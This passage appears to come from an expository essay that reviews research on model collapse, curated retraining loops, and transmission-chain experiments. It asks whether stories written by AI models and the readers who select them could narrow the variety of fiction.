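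Real models can degrade much faster because they also learn imperfectly. Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles and had it write a continuation for every passage. They trained a new copy on those continuations and repeated the process over several rounds. Later copies were worse at predicting real articles. They produced more of the text to which the first model gave a high probability, but as errors built up they also produced some text that it would never have written. When every round included a random 10% of the original articles, the decline was minor.

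This experiment may exaggerate the loss of variety because the researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. Each round therefore favoured typical text even before the next copy was trained on it.

### Keeping the old data

The usual collapse experiment also discards most or all of the earlier data, which developers have no reason to do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared discarding earlier stories with keeping them. They trained small models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size for the next model to train on. The new stories replaced the old ones in one version of the experiment and were added to them in the other, so that the original stories made up a tenth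 of the training data by the tenth model.

When newly generated stories replaced the old ones in the training data, each model predicted the original kind of story less well than the previous model did. When the new stories were added to the old ones instead, the error stayed level or fell. The extra data that later models get from accumulation doesn't explain the difference, because models trained on equally large collections of purely generated stories still got worse, though more slowly.

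A simplified mathematical model suggests why. If data accumulate, round i adds error proportional to 1/i², and the total stays bounded because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. If each dataset replaces the last, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit.

The result is less reassuring about variety than about competence, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text, not how much their stories differed. When they repeated the experiment with pictures of faces, accumulation preserved the main differences, such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses. The equivalent in fiction would be a model that still writes both comedies and tragedies but no longer includes odd minor characters. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written TinyStories, so the text experiment also had no human fiction to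 preserve.

Other work also finds that some real text prevents the worst outcome. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) reports that a small GPT model repeatedly trained on its own output ended up with almost no variety of phrasing, while even a modest share of real text kept it stable. But generated data can still hold back a stable model. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that a model trained on accumulated data ends up worse than one trained on real data alone, and *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving. These results are compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues', because a model can stop improving without getting worse.

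### When people choose which stories to keep

People don't publish everything a model writes. They often ask for several versions and post the one they like, so a reader has already selected some of the generated text that future models will learn from. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse this process, which is the closest formal match to the selection of folk tales by their audiences. A model produces K outputs, a person keeps one, and the next model trains on what people kept. The person keeps output x with probability

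exp(r(x)) / Σ exp(r(x_k))

where r is again the reward and the sum runs over all K outputs. With two outputs this is the Bradley–Terry rule that preference tuning uses.

Take a model that writes lighthouse and dragon stories equally often, and suppose that 60% of choices between the two favour the lighthouse. Each person sees two stories. A quarter of the time both are about lighthouses, a quarter of the time both are about dragons, and half the time there is one of each. The lighthouse's share of the stories people keep is therefore

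0.25 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.55

The second model trains on these stories and writes about lighthouses 55% of the time. Now 30.25% of pairs contain two lighthouse stories and 49.5% are mixed, so the next share is

0.3025 + 0.495 × 0.6 = 0.5995

After two rounds, the even split has become almost exactly 60 to 40. If people choose from a very large number of stories at once, selection is stronger, and the odds in favour of the lighthouse are multiplied by 1.5 in every round:

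| Rounds | Lighthouse share, choosing from two | Choosing from very many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 69% |
| 10 | 89% | 98.3% |
| 20 | 98.7% | 99.97% |

The last column matches the figures for preference tuning with penalty weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, with very many candidates, t rounds of selection have the same effect as tuning once with a penalty weight of 1/t. A community that reposted only its favourite outputs would be unintentionally carrying out preference tuning without a reward model.

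Selection can leave more than one story. In the ideal version of the process, all the stories that tie for the highest reward survive, in their original proportions. If people liked lighthouse stories and dragon stories equally, an even split between them would stay even. But an exact tie is unlikely, and any lasting difference in reward, however small, eventually eliminates the stories with lower reward.

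Adding human stories in every round keeps the lighthouse's share from rising to 100%. Suppose human writers produce equal numbers of lighthouse and dragon stories, and people choose between two stories as before. If human work makes up 10% of each training set, the lighthouse's share settles at about 79%. If it makes up half, the share settles at 55%. Human writing therefore keeps dragon stories from disappearing, but the model still exaggerates the readers' slight preference.

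The outcome also depends on why readers disagree. The formula treats all readers as having the same taste and choosing somewhat at random, with 40% of choices going to the dragon. Suppose instead that 60% of readers always want a lighthouse and 40% always want a dragon. With two stories to choose from, the result is the same, because a reader who wants a dragon often isn't offered one. With four, most readers find what they want, and the model settles at about 68% lighthouses and 32% dragons. More choice can therefore save a minority form if readers have different tastes, but it eliminates that form sooner if they share one taste.

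In both versions of Ferbach and colleagues' model, the person choosing has no memory of earlier rounds and so cannot tire of repetition. The model therefore leaves out satiation, the main force that could have kept oral storytelling varied.

Their experiments used simple artificial data and small photographs rather than text. When they selected pictures that a classifier rated as probably showing aeroplanes, the model produced almost nothing else after ten rounds of retraining. In a second test, closer to the problem with stories, they rewarded the classifier's confidence in any answer. The ten categories still became steadily less evenly represented, because some were easier for the classifier to recognise. Similarly, readers who reward only polish may get more lighthouse stories if models write polished ones more easily. With real photographs mixed in, the categories stayed roughly equal.

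### Tastes that follow the model

Readers' tastes may also change as they read. In *The Clockwork Muse*, Martindale expected audiences to tire of what they see often. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, assume the opposite, that people come to like what a model shows them. They represent taste as a list of numbers w, such as how much a reader values suspense or a happy ending, and update it after every round with

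w_new = (1 − β) w_old + β m

where m is the average of the same features in the model's new output and β is the speed at which taste adapts. If β is 0.1, readers move a tenth of the way towards the model each time.

If readers' tastes are fixed, the story they like best becomes dominant. But if their tastes drift with exposure, any story can become dominant given a large enough initial advantage, because the model makes it more common and people come to like it more. A culture could then end up with the lighthouse even if its readers would have come to prefer another story had that one been more common at the start. Wei and colleagues prove that with a large enough share of reference data, such as human writing, the outcome is the same regardless of the starting point.

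The evidence offered for this assumption comes from experiments in which biased writing assistants shifted users' opinions, but those experiments didn't test taste in stories. Satiation would have the opposite effect, because readers tire of stories they see too often. Nobody knows which effect is stronger for model-written fiction. If satiation is stronger, readers will start to avoid lighthouse stories just as they become dominant.

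The effect of feedback also depends on what people select for. Riis illustrates this with a very simple program that learned from Conan Doyle's fiction to predict each word from the two before it. When the program trained on its own output without any selection, rare word combinations disappeared, so it had to predict from shorter stretches of text and its prose became more generic. Keeping only text that the program could continue fluently preserved longer patterns but made the writing more repetitive. Riis also proves that publishing whatever matches existing statistics erodes the deeper structure of a body of text, whereas rewarding quality, correctness or novelty can preserve it. Folk audiences and editors may do some of both.

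*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports a similar result in two 7-billion-parameter models. Over ten generations, each model learned from 50,000 passages written by the previous generation. Guo and colleagues measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. With no filter, this consistency rose for three generations to 0.47 and then fell to 0.31. Keeping a random 70% of the passages didn't prevent the decline, but keeping the 70% that best conveyed information to another model did. Selecting text that is easy to understand can thus protect the structure of language. It might not protect the variety of plots, since a thousand copies of one clear story would all be easy to understand.

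### Models retelling stories

Models can also lose variety without retraining, if one model's text becomes the next one's prompt. Breithaupt, who found that people preserve a story's surprise better than its facts, used the same telephone-game method to compare people with ChatGPT. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* (Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues, 2024) started with 116 short stories by online workers. Each story went through three retellings by different people and, separately, three by ChatGPT.

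One story is about a lonely old man whose wife is often away looking after a grandchild. He talks politics to neighbours, who make excuses to get back to work. ChatGPT condensed the story in its first retelling and then changed little except the wording. When people retold the story in a chain, the wife gradually became the main character. By their third retelling, she prefers her grandson's company because she and her husband fight about politics, fights that are not in the original.

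Across all the stories, 55–60% of the concepts in each human retelling were new. ChatGPT added far fewer new concepts, especially after its first version. Both preserved the emotional tone, so slightly sad stories stayed slightly sad. On this evidence, human retelling keeps producing new plots, while retelling by a model comes close to copying.

But the comparison was not quite fair, because people read the story on one screen and retold it from memory on the next, while ChatGPT had the whole text in its prompt. Some of the novelty in the human versions must come from forgetting, and some from carelessness. The first person to retell the story about the old man wrote a garbled version that the second had to make sense of. Such accidents may well have given folk tales some of their new plots, but they don't show that people were trying to be more original than the model.

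In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) tested which details a model keeps when it shortens a story. They had ChatGPT summarise texts from five earlier experiments with people, then summarise its own summaries. Like the people, ChatGPT kept more information that was negative, social, threatening or consistent with gender stereotypes. From two invented creation stories, it kept more of the biological oddities, such as hairs that turn into spiders, which listeners also remembered best in Berl and colleagues' study. Another text left unclear whether a man who took an old woman's bag was helping her or stealing it. ChatGPT's summaries usually gave such ambiguous details a negative meaning.

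This is some of the best evidence that models learn biases from human selection of texts. ChatGPT has no evolved fear of threats, so Acerbi and Stubbersfield infer that it learned the bias from texts that people had preferred to keep and pass on. But they found only biases towards certain content, and none of their five experiments tested for a bias towards plots such as a quest or a rise from poverty. A bias towards the negative also seems inconsistent with GPT-4's tendency to write happy endings, though models may behave differently when they summarise and when they invent.

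Most of the change came in the first summary, after which the text was fairly stable. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran longer chains, of 50 steps, and found that in many cases the texts kept changing well after the first step. They started with 20 human texts and had six models, including GPT-4o-mini, rephrase a text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They tracked the text's length, reading difficulty, positivity and toxicity (rude or disrespectful language).

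Perez and colleagues describe the results with attractors, the values towards which a chain tends wherever it starts. They fit a straight line,

final value = a + s × initial value

which has a fixed point at a / (1 − s). The strength of the attractor is 1 − s. Suppose that a is 0.3 and s is 0.4 for positivity, on a scale from −1 to 1. A gloomy text at −0.5 ends the chain at 0.1. Another chain takes it to 0.34 and a third to 0.44, on the way to the fixed point at 0.5.

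Attractors were strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, so the original text mattered less when a model had more freedom. This fits the finding that open prompts such as "Write a story" lead a model to the material it produces most often. Toxicity fell almost to zero in nearly every chain. GPT-4o-mini and the largest Llama model had weaker attractors than several of the other models, which gives some reason to hope that better models preserve more of the text they are given.

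However, a strong attractor in this sense doesn't guarantee that texts become alike. If every chain forgot its starting text and ended somewhere random, s would be zero and the attractor would have maximum strength, even though the final texts might vary widely. The study also didn't measure plots. Stronger evidence of convergence comes from pictures. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes an experiment in which one program drew a picture from a text, another described the picture, and the description became the next text. All 700 runs, across seven temperatures, ended in one of 12 visual motifs.

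Other chains drift into error, which can make a story novel but is hardly a sign of creativity. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) passed texts back and forth between languages and found that longer chains distorted them more. By the tenth step, one news item said a bus had been fined $50,000 because a large rock had fallen off it.

### Do people who use models write more alike?

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on human writers. In it, 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people judged the stories. Access to five ideas raised ratings for novelty by about 8% and for usefulness, which included whether a publisher might develop the story, by about 9%. Less creative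 writers gained the most. But stories by writers with access to one idea were about a tenth more similar to one another than stories by people who worked alone.

Each writer had a good reason to take the help, and the loss of variety appeared only when somebody compared the stories, as with the raters and the lighthouse. A judge who reads a few stories can't tell how many other writers received a similar idea, so a story can seem more novel even though it makes the whole set less novel.

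The effect is modest, and it depends on everyone consulting the same source and on what people would have seen otherwise. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024), more than 800 people thought of new uses for everyday objects after looking at examples from earlier participants, ChatGPT or a mixture of the two. Their ideas then became examples for later participants. Heavy exposure to ChatGPT's ideas made the participants' ideas more diverse as a group, though no more creative individually.

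The two results can be reconciled because the studies made different comparisons. Doshi and Hauser compared writers who had AI ideas with writers who had no examples. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared AI examples with human ones, which can also lead people to imitate. Using a chatbot may therefore make a novelist's work less individual if she would otherwise start from nothing, but perhaps not if she would otherwise draw on this year's bestsellers. Ashkinaze and colleagues also studied uses for an object, which are much simpler than stories, so their result may not apply to plots.

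In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) placed 879 people, along with AI agents, in grids where each member repeatedly chose a neighbour's story, changed it and passed it on. At first the AI-only networks produced the most creative and diverse stories, but over time the mixed networks of people and AI agents became more diverse. People tended to keep something of the story they received, while the AI agents kept little of it.

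This experiment comes closest to reproducing a storytelling culture in a laboratory, because members selected stories as well as rewriting them. It suggests that a few human participants can help a network in roughly the same way that human data help training. It also shows why a single round is a poor guide, since stopping early would have made the AI-only networks look the most varied.

### How much of this is already happening?

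Models already learn from stories written by other models, as OLMo 3 did during post-training. The selection that Ferbach and colleagues describe has happened with pictures, since one public dataset consists of the images that Midjourney users chose to enlarge.

However, these are single turns of the loop, and the experiments that continue for ten generations all took place in laboratories, mostly with small models. Developers also try to break the loop. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) reports that developers clean their data, watermark generated text and set rules for its use, or else rely on "blissful ignorance". If models were learning from each other, we would expect newer models to give more similar answers, as Patel and colleagues found, but companies that use similar data and methods could produce the same trend without any loop.

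Generated stories have reached readers as well. Rettberg and Wigers mention Gathertales, a website of folk-style tales such as "The Witch Doctor of Otavalo". Most appear to be AI-generated rather than retellings, and they tend to follow the same patterns as the stories that gpt-4o-mini wrote for 236 countries. If a future model were trained on these tales as examples of world folklore, it would learn a chatbot's portrayal of places such as Ecuador.

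For books, the scale is harder to establish. In September 2023 Amazon limited authors on its self-publishing service to three new titles a day, which still allows one person to publish more than a thousand books a year. Amazon said at the time that it had not seen a spike in new titles, and we can't infer from the limit how many people come near it. The number of titles is also a poor measure of influence, because a book that nobody buys has little effect on readers' tastes, though it can still end up in a training set. Amazon requires authors to tell it when AI has generated a book's text, but it introduced that rule without a public label, so buyers and anyone collecting human-written fiction have to guess which books AI wrote.
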